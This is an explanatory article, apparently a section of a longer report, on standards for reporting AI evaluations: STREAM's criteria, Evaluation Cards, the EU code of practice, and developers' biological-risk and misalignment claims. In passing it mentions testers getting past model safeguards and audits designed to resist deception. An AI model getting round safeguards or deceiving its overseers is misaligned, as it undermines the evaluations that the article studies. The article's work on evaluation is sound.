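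A model can score below a limit by chance. If it answers 27 of 50 questions correctly, it scores 54%, but the Wilson interval runs from 40.4% to 67.0%, so its true rate could be above 60%. McCaslin and colleagues ask for an interval elsewhere in the report, but they do not require the whole interval to fall below the limit. Evaluators who want to rule out an ability should add that requirement, just as the retailer requires the lower end of its interval to reach 96%.

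They should also explain what the interval covers. McCaslin and colleagues' example of a full-credit answer for this criterion is a score of 47.3% from ten runs, with a 95% interval from 42.1% to 52.5%. The interval's width matches the variation between runs reported in a neighbouring example, so it appears to describe accuracy only on the questions in the test. If the test had 50 questions, each marked right or wrong, random selection of the questions would add about 14 points of uncertainty on either side. A developer could therefore receive full credit for an interval that makes the result look much more precise than it is.

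Under the interpretation criteria, a report should state what evidence would have "falsified" its conclusion. In the example, the fictional developer lists five possible findings and commits to raising the model's risk rating if at least three occur. The list includes the model beating the average human expert on two or more benchmarks, and access to the model raising novices' success by at least 30 percentage points. The developer gives the list to British and American government institutes before testing begins, so it cannot quietly change the conditions later.

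Registering the conditions in advance makes the conclusion much more credible, but the criterion as worded only requires the developer to state whether it did so. A developer that answered "no" could apparently still earn full credit.

Developers must also describe notable disagreements over what the results mean. In the example, three of the eight people on the safety team object to the risk rating for different reasons. One wants a higher rating as a precaution, another wants four to six more weeks of testing, and the third thinks the model will improve faster after release than the forecast assumes. An outside panel backs the original rating two to one, and the company keeps it but schedules the next evaluation sooner. Readers who saw only the rating would not know how close the decision was.

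Another criterion covers how long the team had to consider the results. McCaslin and colleagues report that teams had only hours or days for some past releases.

Graders give each criterion one point, half a point or nothing. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report detailed enough for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion. The grade covers the reporting, not the tests, so a developer can earn full marks for a badly designed test by describing it well enough for readers to find the flaws. A buyer should therefore not treat a high grade as a safety rating.

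### Collecting results automatically

Developers may not fill in a 28-part form. Few organisations have adopted this kind of documentation in the past, partly because it duplicates work, according to *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026). The system described in the paper instead collects existing results and benchmark descriptions automatically, and alerts readers to missing settings, incomplete documentation, who ran the test, and conflicting scores.

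The system also traces each score to the exact test behind it. For example, it traces a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on the mathematics benchmark MATH to an accuracy figure that the company Artificial Analysis reported for a version called MATH-500. Comparing that figure with another model's score on the full benchmark would mean comparing results from two different tests.

Automatic collection cannot recover information that nobody published. Reuel and colleagues leave decisions made before a test, such as how to analyze the results, to other records. A retailer can therefore learn from their cards that the vendor ran its own test, but not whether the vendor would have delayed the launch after a worse result.

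### Which standards bind anyone?

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a binding standard. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which is law. The code's safety chapter applies to developers of the most capable models, so it would not cover a company that only builds a refund agent on one of them. The international network's guide notes that the chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity (that the result is sound within the test itself), external validity and reproducibility.

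Companies that sign the code also send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why they consider a model's remaining risks acceptable. The report must state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold, a requirement that resembles STREAM's criterion on falsification. The public may see only a summary of the report.

| Standard | On uncertainty | On limits and interpretation | Force |
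|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI 800-2 draft | Confidence interval or standard error | Claims limited to what the test covers | Voluntary |
| ISED's guidance | Confidence intervals in almost all evaluations | Intended use, limitations and conflicts of interest | Voluntary |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's guide | Enough questions and runs for the purpose | Interpretation is out of scope | Voluntary |
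| McCaslin and colleagues' STREAM | Interval or standard error, with the number of runs | Scores that rule abilities in or out, falsification and disagreements | Voluntary |
| Reuel and colleagues' Evaluation Cards | Warnings about conflicting scores | Warnings about missing information | Voluntary |
| EU code of practice | A safety margin for uncertainty | Why the risk is acceptable, and when that would change | Commitment by signatories, tied to EU law |

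Even a complete report leaves readers relying on the company's word. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, January 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for audits of AI companies. The lowest involves a time-limited audit of particular systems. At the highest, auditors would check continuously, using methods designed to work even if the company tried to deceive them. Publishing the level with the auditor's conclusion would help readers decide how much to trust that conclusion.

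### What published results leave out

Reuel and colleagues applied their system to 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results from 30 organisations. In 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt format or the limit on answer length. Where developers and outside evaluators had both reported on the same thing, developers had supplied 0.0% of these settings and outside evaluators 16.6%.

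The benchmarks were also poorly documented. For the median benchmark, the available documentation covered only 10.7% of the items that Reuel and colleagues looked for.

For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so a buyer looking for another party's result would usually find none. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. Some of these gaps could be due to chance or different prompts, but readers often cannot tell because the reports omit the settings that might explain them.

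These figures probably overstate how much developers fail to publish. Contributors and software gather the database's records from many sources, and they may have missed settings described in an appendix. But most buyers are no more likely to find those settings.

Reports often omit intervals too. Most of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed had none, and in a 2026 review of studies on fairness in AI hiring, 21 of 28 sets of results were point estimates without a range.

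There is less evidence on how system cards would score under STREAM. McCaslin and colleagues tried the criteria on several existing reports, and five people graded two of those reports to test whether graders agreed with each other. But the graded report in the paper is a stylised illustration, so it does not show how any real developer scored.

McCaslin and colleagues describe gaps in real reports. For its o3 model, OpenAI changed an existing test of laboratory procedures from multiple-choice to open-ended questions, to make it harder and more realistic. The researchers accept that such changes can improve a test, but outsiders can understand them only if the developer documents them well. A reader who didn't notice the change could compare o3's score with multiple-choice scores and underestimate the model.

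Readers also need to know which version of a model produced a score. OpenAI's earlier o1 model did better on two tests with safeguards than without them. The training that removes safeguards may also make a model less capable, contrary to the usual assumption that removing them reveals its full ability. McCaslin and colleagues therefore recommend testing both versions.

### From test scores to safety claims

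In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), Stein-Perlman argued that developers published test results without explaining why the results showed that a model was safe. OpenAI had concluded that its models were close to being able to give novices meaningful help with known biological threats, but were not yet able to. Yet o3 matched or beat human experts on most of the biology tests OpenAI published for it. OpenAI did not explain how these scores fit its conclusion, or what score would have changed it.

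Google DeepMind's claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro had a similar gap. The company concluded that the model did not consistently help people through the hardest stages of making a weapon. According to Stein-Perlman, it shared results from only six multiple-choice tests, without a human comparison. Readers couldn't tell whether Google thought the model was weaker than an expert or that even an expert-level score would not be dangerous.

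Both conclusions may have been right. Answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing it, so a model could beat experts on a written test and still be of little use to a novice in the lab. Companies may also have relied on evidence too dangerous to publish. These are reasonable defences, but readers can assess them only if they appear in the report. Stein-Perlman later gave feedback on STREAM, whose criteria on thresholds, baselines and falsification would fill most of these gaps.

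As models improve, easy tests become less useful for showing that a model lacks an ability. A low score can show this, but a high score leaves the question open. Developers then need stronger evidence, such as an uplift study, or have to accept that they cannot rule the ability out.

Anthropic reached that point with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. In a controlled trial on planning how to acquire a biological weapon, people who used the model scored about two and a half times as high as people with only the internet. Anthropic decided it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the level of ability that called for stronger safeguards, so it released the model with those safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues consider such trials valuable, but warn that their value may be limited if outsiders cannot examine the method.

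A company needs much less evidence to say it "cannot rule out" a danger than to say the danger is absent. One worrying result may be enough. But "cannot rule out" covers everything from a remote possibility to near certainty, so readers need separate evidence that the safeguards work to judge whether releasing the model was safe. A developer that releases a model after making such a statement should therefore report how well the safeguards worked in tests and which result would have stopped the release.

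More recent reports link evidence to conclusions better, though some remain hard to check. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" and explained why. But neither rating is a probability, so readers cannot tell whether the estimated risk doubled or grew a hundredfold, and nobody will be able to calculate a Brier score for it.

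METR stated that its results could not set an upper limit on Claude Mythos 5's abilities. This is a good example of a qualified claim because it asserts no more than the test supports. It also implies that better evidence would come from tasks hard enough for the model to fail.

OpenAI's predictions for GPT-5.4 came closer to meeting STREAM's requirements, because the researchers registered them in advance and later published their errors along with their successes. Their method suits behaviour common enough to count after release, so it could not settle a claim about biological weapons.

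### What fuller reporting costs

Some details could help attackers, such as exactly how testers got past a model's safeguards. ISED suggests giving different levels of detail to the public, to trusted bodies such as government institutes, and to the developer, who needs the full findings to fix the problems. If a set of questions is too dangerous to publish, evaluators can describe how they wrote and checked it, and include harmless invented examples.

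Companies can also use secrecy as an excuse to withhold embarrassing results. McCaslin and colleagues try to prevent this by asking a developer that leaves out sensitive details to show those details to an independent body, which then adds a statement to the report. Readers still have to trust that body, but it has less reason than the developer to hide a bad result.

Published questions can also leak into the training data of later models. ISED recommends holding some questions back and comparing a model's scores on the public and private sets. Evaluators still disagree about how many to withhold. The share may have to be large, because developers can use the public questions to generate similar ones for training.

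Keeping test questions private conflicts with another aim of the standards. NIST's draft encourages evaluators to release transcripts of their tests. The Princeton researchers, who found wrong charges and refunds by checking transcripts, consider them essential for judging whether agents are safe. But a transcript usually contains the test question, so publishing all of them would soon spoil the test. The refund agent's vendor could instead let a serious buyer read the 200 conversations under a confidentiality agreement.

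Good reporting takes time, often just before a launch. McCaslin and colleagues drafted sample answers and found that many criteria need only a few sentences, because the evaluators already have the information. Comparisons with people can be much more expensive. In one sample answer, 15 experts are paid $200 an hour for up to eight hours each, a total of up to $24,000 before bonuses. The standard lets developers omit the comparison if they explain why, but the score is then harder to interpret.

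ISED advises that disclosure be proportionate to a system's risks and likely impact. The refund vendor hardly needs a panel of experts, but it could easily record who graded the cases, which version of the agent was tested, and what score would have delayed the launch.

Long forms also encourage people to fill in boxes without thinking. McCaslin and colleagues tried to avoid this by replacing vague questions with specific ones. For example, they ask whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key instead of asking how a developer built the test. ISED warns that overly rigid rules may encourage gaming.

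Specific questions don't entirely solve the problem. A vendor can write "no notable disagreements arose" without having asked its staff, and no outsider would know. A pass mark that the vendor sent to the retailer before the test is harder to fake, because the retailer has a dated copy.
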